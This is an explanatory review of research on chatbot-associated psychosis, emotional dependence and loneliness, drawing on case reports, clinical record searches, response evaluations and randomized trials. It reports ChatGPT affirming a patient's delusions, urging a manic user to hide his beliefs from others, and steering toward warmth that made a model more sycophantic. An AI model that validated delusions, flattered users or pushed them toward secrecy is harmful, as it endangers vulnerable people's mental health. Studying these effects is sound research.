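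In *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, Buck and Maheux found that young adults at elevated risk of psychosis were much more likely to treat a chatbot as a friend, therapist or romantic partner, and also reported more delusion-like experiences. The study surveyed participants only once, so it can't show whether the chatbot's humanlike role contributed to those experiences.

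Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025), in *You're Not Crazy*, suspect that some users make the mistake of treating the chatbot as more than human, which they call "deification". They cite research in which people's trust in language models depended on how intelligent they thought the models were, not on how human the models seemed. If this is right, a chatbot that never claimed to have feelings could still be dangerous to users who treat it as an oracle.

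A good experiment would keep the chatbot's level of agreement with the user fixed and vary its claims of consciousness. Mehta and colleagues think it would be unethical to manipulate a chatbot to provoke delusions. Østergaard wants closely monitored experiments with volunteers.

### Two patients

Pierre and colleagues, psychiatrists at the University of California, San Francisco, describe a patient, Ms. A, a 26-year-old medical professional who understood how language models work. She had depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, for which she took a stimulant, but had never been psychotic. After 36 hours without sleep while on call, she began using GPT-4o, partly to find out whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself.

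She stayed up another night, pressing ChatGPT to "unlock" her brother and telling it to use "magical realism energy". It warned her that it could not replace him and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. But it also listed traces of him online and said that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging. As her conviction grew, it told her, "You’re not crazy. You’re not stuck. You’re at the edge of something." Hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and convinced that she could communicate with him. Her doctors stopped the stimulant and gave her antipsychotic drugs. When she went home after seven days, she no longer had delusions.

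Her outpatient psychiatrist then stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant. She went back to ChatGPT, named it Alfred after Batman's butler, and used it for therapy and advice about a man she liked. By then it ran on GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate". Three months after the first episode she lost sleep while travelling, and the delusions about her brother returned. This time she also believed that ChatGPT was taking over her phone. She spent three more days in hospital.

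The relapse is a reason to doubt that the chatbot caused her illness, because her second set of delusions arose largely without its encouragement. She was short of sleep and taking the stimulant both times. In the logs from the first episode, however, the chatbot helps build the belief, which a radio could not have done. Pierre and colleagues conclude that the chatbot played a facilitating role.

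A Danish man in his twenties had fewer risk factors. He had no personal or family history of mental illness, took no drugs, and slept about eight hours a night according to his smartwatch. But he was under strain, with a thesis to finish and serious illness in his family. In 2025 he uploaded about 200 pages of his diary to ChatGPT and asked for a psychological assessment, which made him feel that it knew him. Over the following weeks he came to believe that he belonged to a secret resistance movement and could protect Europe from American tariffs by predicting the stock market. ChatGPT confirmed these beliefs and urged him to keep them from people who wouldn't understand.

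He entered hospital with mania, a state of abnormally high energy and mood, and kept receiving confirmation from the chatbot there. Seven months after discharge, he had no symptoms and a full-time job. He is sure the episode would never have happened without ChatGPT. Østergaard, whose hypothesis the case supports, and his co-author on the case report agree. The case is the best evidence so far for a causal role, but people can have a first manic episode without any earlier illness, and nobody can know whether the man would have had one anyway.

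The New York Times surveyed more than 100 clinicians about such patients for an article in January 2026. *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization*, in Becker's Behavioral Health, reports that a Vanderbilt psychologist had seen seven patients in a year whose delusions escalated after long conversations with AI, some of them with no history of mental illness. A forensic psychiatrist in California said chatbots had intensified the delusions of two of the roughly 30 people she evaluated in a year for violent felony charges. Clinicians who have seen a striking case are probably more likely to talk to a reporter, so the survey doesn't show how common these patients are.

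### How many patients?

Østergaard's group searched notes from September 2022 to June 2025 in the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in one Danish region. They looked for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and common misspellings, and two assessors read the matching notes. In 38 patients, chatbot use seemed to have had harmful consequences. The most common problem was delusions, in 11 patients, followed by suicidality or self-harm, in six. Another 32 patients had used chatbots in ways that looked constructive, for example to understand their symptoms or to relieve loneliness.

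Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, did a similar search at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. Among 215,712 mental health patients seen between December 2022 and April 2026, they found 28 (0.013%) with a diagnosed psychotic disorder whose chatbot use had made their psychosis worse. They judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 cases, was itself the subject of the delusion in six, and had brought on symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three.

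Seventeen of the 28 (61%) were in their first psychotic episode, compared with three of 17 psychotic patients whose chatbot use was harmless. The researchers think people may be especially vulnerable early in the illness. Clinicians may also ask more questions about a patient's recent life when the psychosis is new. Twenty-five of the 28 had taken psychiatric medication before, so being in a first episode doesn't mean a patient was previously well.

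Both studies probably miss most cases, because a search can only find what a clinician wrote down. The Danish student mentioned ChatGPT in the emergency department, but the staff didn't follow it up, and its role became known only after he contacted a journalist about six months after his discharge. People who never see a psychiatrist have no psychiatric notes to search. Østergaard told Aarhus University's *New research* that his study shows "the tip of the iceberg". The studies can also count cases they shouldn't, when a clinician blames a chatbot for a decline that would have happened without it.

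The Vanderbilt patients had seven different diagnoses, although the popular name "AI psychosis" suggests a single illness with a known cause. Eight had unspecified psychosis, seven had bipolar disorder with psychotic features, seven had schizophrenia, and the other six had four further diagnoses between them. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) instead uses "AI-associated psychosis", which means that AI use and psychosis occur together, without implying that one causes the other.

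"Psychosis" may be the wrong word for some users. Someone who wrongly believes that he has transformed mathematics may have no hallucinations and think clearly about everything else. *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or “AI Psychosis”* describes a psychiatric tradition of understanding psychosis as a change in a person's whole relation to self and world, not just a false belief. *An Echo Chamber of One* proposes "psychological destabilisation" for the wider range of effects. The Vanderbilt study could not count people with these milder problems because it required a diagnosis of psychosis.

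### OpenAI's 0.07%

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users that month, so this is roughly 560,000 people a week. *AI in Psychotherapy* gives a figure of 630,000, based on a later total of 900 million users.

These are people whose messages contain possible signs of illness, whatever caused it. Any product with 800 million users will have many who live with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder, and some of them will write to it while unwell. To estimate the harm done by ChatGPT, OpenAI would have to know how many of them would have been just as ill without it. The figure could also miss people ChatGPT has harmed if their delusions sound plausible enough to escape detection.

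OpenAI's figure can't be compared with the 0.013% that Bergson and colleagues report, though they write that their result "converges" with it. OpenAI counted signs in ordinary users' messages over one week, while the Vanderbilt researchers counted diagnosed patients over more than three years, and only those whose notes linked a chatbot to worse symptoms. OpenAI's percentage is also more than five times as high.

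### How ChatGPT responds to delusional messages

Elaine Shen, Amandeep Jutla and colleagues tested ChatGPT's replies in *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*, which JAMA Psychiatry published in March 2026. They wrote 79 messages with signs of psychosis, such as paranoia or grandiosity, and 79 ordinary messages of similar length and style. In August 2025 they sent each one to three versions of ChatGPT. Clinicians rated each reply completely appropriate, somewhat appropriate or completely inappropriate, without knowing which version had produced it.

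The psychotic messages got worse replies from every version. When the researchers analysed each version separately, the free version's odds of a worse rating were 43 times as high for psychotic messages as for ordinary ones. The odds were 14 times as high with GPT-4o and 9 times as high with the paid version of GPT-5. When the researchers analysed all three together, the figure for the free version was 26, which headlines reported as "26 times more likely". Odds are not the same as likelihood. If 5% of ordinary messages had received a poor reply, 26 times the odds would mean that about 58% of psychotic messages did, which is nearly 12 times as likely.

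Jutla told Dolan (2026), in *ChatGPT’s free version is 26 times more likely to respond inappropriately*, that GPT-4o and GPT-5 did not differ statistically. He thinks the test may understate the problem, because it used single messages and chatbots tend to get worse in long conversations.

Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, tested longer conversations. They had another language model play a user drawn to conspiracies, grand theories or manic ideas, and research assistants scored ChatGPT's replies over 20 turns. In the ordinary chat window, GPT-4o flattered, escalated, reinforced delusions or gave harmful advice three times as much as GPT-5, after adjusting for severity. But GPT-5 was only slightly better at pushing back, calming the user down or suggesting help. This may explain why the clinicians in the JAMA Psychiatry test saw so little improvement, since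 a reply can avoid reinforcing a delusion without addressing the user's illness.

Later models may do better. Bergson and colleagues cite a 2026 simulation study in which GPT-4o did particularly badly in long conversations, while GPT-5.2 Instant was more likely to challenge delusional premises. Such results go out of date quickly. When Kirgis and colleagues retested one model through its developer interface two months later, its behaviour had completely reversed under the same name. Their audit also can't show whether GPT-5 claims to be conscious less than GPT-4o does, because they left that item out of the benchmark they adapted.

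## Emotional dependence and loneliness

Delusions seem to affect a small minority of chatbot users, but using chatbots for company has become common. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues surveyed 2,028 British adults before the main trial in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, 8% weekly and 4% daily. They usually used general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT (68%) and rarely used products designed for companionship (5%).

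The clinicians worry that these users will become emotionally dependent, meaning that they feel a need for the chatbot and distress at losing it. A chatbot answers at any hour and usually requires nothing in return, so talking to it takes less effort than calling a friend. It relieves loneliness for a while. But friendships need upkeep, and someone who keeps choosing the chatbot sees less of other people, grows lonelier and goes back to it. Mitch Prinstein described much the same cycle in teenagers.

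This account claims both that chatbots bring brief relief and that they displace people, but either could be true without the other. The economists Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Generative AI Use and Well-Being*, set out opposing predictions before they ran a large French trial. Talking to a chatbot about personal matters might help people work through their concerns or make them ruminate. It might make them more willing to see friends, or it might replace those friends. Loneliness could also cause heavy chatbot use rather than result from it.

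### Relief that may not last

Some of the best evidence that AI companions can relieve loneliness comes from *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, by De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024). The researchers asked about 1,100 people to rate their loneliness on a 100-point scale every day for a week, and gave one group an AI companion to talk to. That group's loneliness fell by an average of 16 points, according to the researchers' account in To Vima. The published version (2026) also reports an experiment in which an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as another person did.

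In *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, 296 first-semester university students spent two weeks either texting daily with a supportive chatbot called Sam, texting with another student, or writing a brief journal entry. PsyPost's *AI chatbots offer empathy but still fail to cure loneliness* reports that texting improved students' moods straight afterwards, whether they wrote to Sam or to a person. After two weeks, though, only the students with a human partner were less lonely, while Sam's users were as lonely as the journal writers.

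The chatbot, Sam, expressed more empathy than the human partners. Li, one of the researchers, suggests in UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* that chatbot users "never have the chance to give something back". If Li is right, not having to give anything back makes a chatbot easy company but also keeps its comfort from lasting.

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, found neither benefit nor harm overall. They assigned 183 people to spend ten minutes a day for 21 days with the companion app Replika or with word games. The groups did not differ in loneliness or social health. People who saw Replika as more humanlike were more likely to say it had improved their relationships, but their social health scores did not support this. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*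 reports that, four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than Replika.

That last result counts against calling companions inherently addictive. The null result for loneliness is weaker evidence, because only 155 people finished the trial. A trial of that size can reliably detect only differences of nearly half a standard deviation (the typical spread in people's scores) or more, and larger trials have found much smaller effects.

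### The MIT and OpenAI trial

The most widely reported study of dependence is *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), by Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI. They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which differed in mode and topic. People used text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and they talked about whatever they liked, a personal topic such as what they were grateful for, or an impersonal one such as how history had shaped technology.

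The researchers measured loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and "problematic use", meaning compulsive use with harmful consequences. Participants chatted for an average of 5.3 minutes a day, and even the heaviest user averaged less than 28.

In the first version of the paper, from March 2025, people in both voice groups were slightly less lonely and less dependent than people who typed, after adjustment for time spent chatting. These advantages faded among heavy users. Personal conversations were associated with slightly more loneliness but less dependence. The adjustment was a weakness because the assigned mode affected how long people chatted (4.4 minutes a day with text and 6.2 with the engaging voice). Adjusting for something the treatment has changed can create or hide differences between groups.

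The revised version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, no longer reports benefits from voice. It reports no significant effect of any assigned condition on any of the four outcomes. It still reports that people who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever group they were in. Articles that cite the trial as proof that voice eases loneliness, or that personal talk increases it, rely on the superseded analysis.

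Participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so the link between heavy use and loneliness can't show that use caused the loneliness. A man might start the month with the highest possible loneliness score, 32, and finish at 22. He would be much less lonely than before, but still lonelier than most of the other participants. If loneliness had also made him a heavy user, he would add to a raw correlation between heavy use and loneliness even though his own loneliness fell.

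Fang and colleagues adjusted for people's starting scores, which should account for most of this man's case, but not for events during the month. For example, someone whose partner leaves in the second week becomes lonelier and also has more empty evenings to fill with ChatGPT. The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot, so the small average fall in loneliness across all participants could reflect the season or anything else that changed that month.

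In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, a companion study of ordinary users, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used a language model to search more than three million conversations for emotional cues, such as a user seeking support or the chatbot using a pet name. No human read the conversations. A small number of users produced a disproportionate share of these cues, while most used ChatGPT in a neutral or practical way. An average across all users could therefore look harmless even if a few became deeply attached.

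The researchers also surveyed 4,076 users of ChatGPT's voice mode: 1,743 "power users" and a random comparison group of 2,333. Power users were slightly more likely to regard ChatGPT as a friend and to be upset by changes in its voice or personality, but only a minority in each group called it a friend. Users chose whether to answer, and the survey doesn't establish whether heavy use led people to see ChatGPT as a friend or seeing it as a friend led them to use it more.

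### Turning warmth up and down

Kirk and colleagues got round this problem by varying the chatbot's relationship-seeking behaviour itself and letting chance decide who met which version. Their method works inside the model. A language model converts text into long lists of numbers and passes them through many layers before it produces the next word. The researchers trained a further list of numbers, a "steering vector", on thousands of pairs of replies, one friendly and one businesslike. At a middle layer of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, they then replaced the model's numbers *h* with

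*h* + λ*v*

where *v* is the steering vector and λ is the dose. At λ = +1 the chatbot is at its most personal, with jokes, simulated emotion and claims of lived experience. At λ = −1 it is cold and formal. Written instructions could do something similar, but users can talk a chatbot out of those. When simulated users asked for a change of manner, chatbots that relied on instructions moved by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking. The steered model moved by less than a quarter of a point.

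Of the 3,534 British adults in the trials, 2,028 signed up for five-to-ten-minute conversations every weekday for a month, at one of five doses, and the other 1,506 had a single session. The researchers also randomized whether people discussed their emotional lives or British policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations.

Users of the relationship-seeking versions became more attached overall than users of the cold ones. They scored 6 points higher on a 100-point scale of separation distress, measured by agreement with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". They also rated themselves nearly 6 points more likely to seek AI companionship in future. After the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, partly because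 the relationship-seeking versions had lost some of their appeal and partly because people had come to like the cold ones more.

Kirk and colleagues found that a chatbot's warmth made no detectable difference to people's mental health or social connection. They combined questionnaires on depression, anxiety and wellbeing into one score, and most of those on loneliness and social ties into another. The estimates were precise enough to rule out anything but a small effect on either score over a month. Both groups talked to a chatbot, so the result shows only that a warm one was no better or worse for loneliness than a cold one.

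The researchers also looked for individuals who came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern they treat as an early signal of dependency. For every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, one extra person showed it. Epidemiologists call this figure the number needed to harm:

1 ÷ (share affected with the warm version − share affected with the cold version) = 23

The difference in shares is therefore 1/23, or about 4 percentage points. Across the whole trial, 23% of people showed the pattern, which implies roughly 25% with warm versions and 21% with cold ones. Most people who showed it with a warm version would probably have shown it with a cold one too. The difference was 1/11 between people who had emotional conversations with a warm version and those who discussed policy with a cold one.

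"Harm" is a strong word for this, because the classification depends on whether each person's ratings drifted up or down. Someone who grew slightly sadder at the end of each week and slightly more bored would count. The classification isn't a diagnosis of addiction, and the trial found no accompanying loss of wellbeing. The trial does show that warmth can make people want a chatbot more without giving them more of what they wanted from it.

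Attachment and appeal both peaked at a moderate setting, λ = 0.5, and people found the warmest version off-putting. This should worry developers more than a steady rise would, because commercial models are near the peak. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking rose by almost a point a year on a ten-point scale. The typical 2025 model matched a λ of about 0.3. Training on ratings of single replies would encourage this rise, since warmth is most appealing at first.

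Talking with a warm version for a few minutes a day over a month also changed what members of the general public believed about AI. They rated AI assistants 11 points higher for seeming conscious, and 5 points higher for actually being conscious and having feelings. Most still thought AI was not conscious, and a single session had no such effect on belief.

The trials can't show which part of relationship-seeking was responsible, because the vector changed every part at once. It also made the model more sycophantic, raising its sycophancy score from 37% to 89% across a slightly wider range of doses than the trials used. Some of the attachment may have come from flattery rather than displayed emotion.

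### Does the chatbot take the place of people?

Surveys that follow people for a year can capture long-term use that experiments miss, but they have trouble establishing cause and effect. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries. When they measured loneliness with one question about emotional isolation, more social chatbot use predicted more loneliness later. When they used a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not predict a loss of connection. The psychologists call their analyses exploratory and urge caution.

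Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes a survey of 1,131 Character.AI users by Stanford University researchers. Heavy use was associated with lower wellbeing among people who had few friends or relatives to confide in, especially if they had come for companionship. Heavy users who took pride in their use or found it meaningful tended to score well on wellbeing. Only 12% gave companionship as their main reason for using the app, yet about half described their chatbots with words like "friend" or "romantic partner". Asking people why they use the app may therefore miss many who treat their chatbots as companions.

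*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) followed up with Character.AI users after an average of 12 months. People who were more engaged with chatbots spent less time with others in person, and those who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing. This is consistent with chatbots displacing in-person contact, but the researchers measured all three at the follow-up, so they can't tell whether the chatbot use or the lack of contact came first. The sample also shrank from 1,182 people to 439.

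In an experiment reported in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, the French economists Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked half of their participants to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the others carried on as usual. Those asked to chat became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed in mood, and they ate more dinners alone. The trial had 12,365 participants, who on average found the conversations pleasant, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*. Louis Fréget told her that AI conversations might sometimes "reinforce grievances or prolong rumination" and leave people less inclined to go out.

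The French trial is the strongest evidence that personal conversations with AI can cause loneliness, because participants were randomly assigned to have them. The size of the effect matters as much as its direction, though, because the economists planned a trial large enough to detect an effect of 0.06 standard deviations, which few people would notice in themselves. Some of the harm may also have come from the instruction to discuss personal concerns every day. Keeping a diary might have had the same effect, but the trial had no diary group for comparison. In the British trials, people who discussed their emotions with a chatbot for a month ended up with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed policy, whether the chatbot was warm or cold.

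In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, and blocked 36 services in their browsers. The 14-day group became less lonely than the one-day group, by a tenth of a standard deviation. They saw more people in person and felt better supported, although their mood and wider wellbeing did not change. The difference in loneliness was still there two weeks after the ban ended.

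The trial has weaknesses. Everyone knew whether they had given up AI, and more of the one-day group dropped out (26% against 14%). The researchers also enrolled only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably kept out the most dependent users. The trial is still the most direct test of displacement, and some participants described how it happened, saying they had asked relatives for recipes and colleagues for ideas instead of asking ChatGPT.

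The participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical help, not companionship. Productivity was the most frequent reason for using it for 84% of them, and relationships and personal reflection made up about 3% of the conversations the researchers collected. A less humanlike chatbot would have given them the same help with, for example, a recipe, so they would still have had no reason to call their mothers for it.
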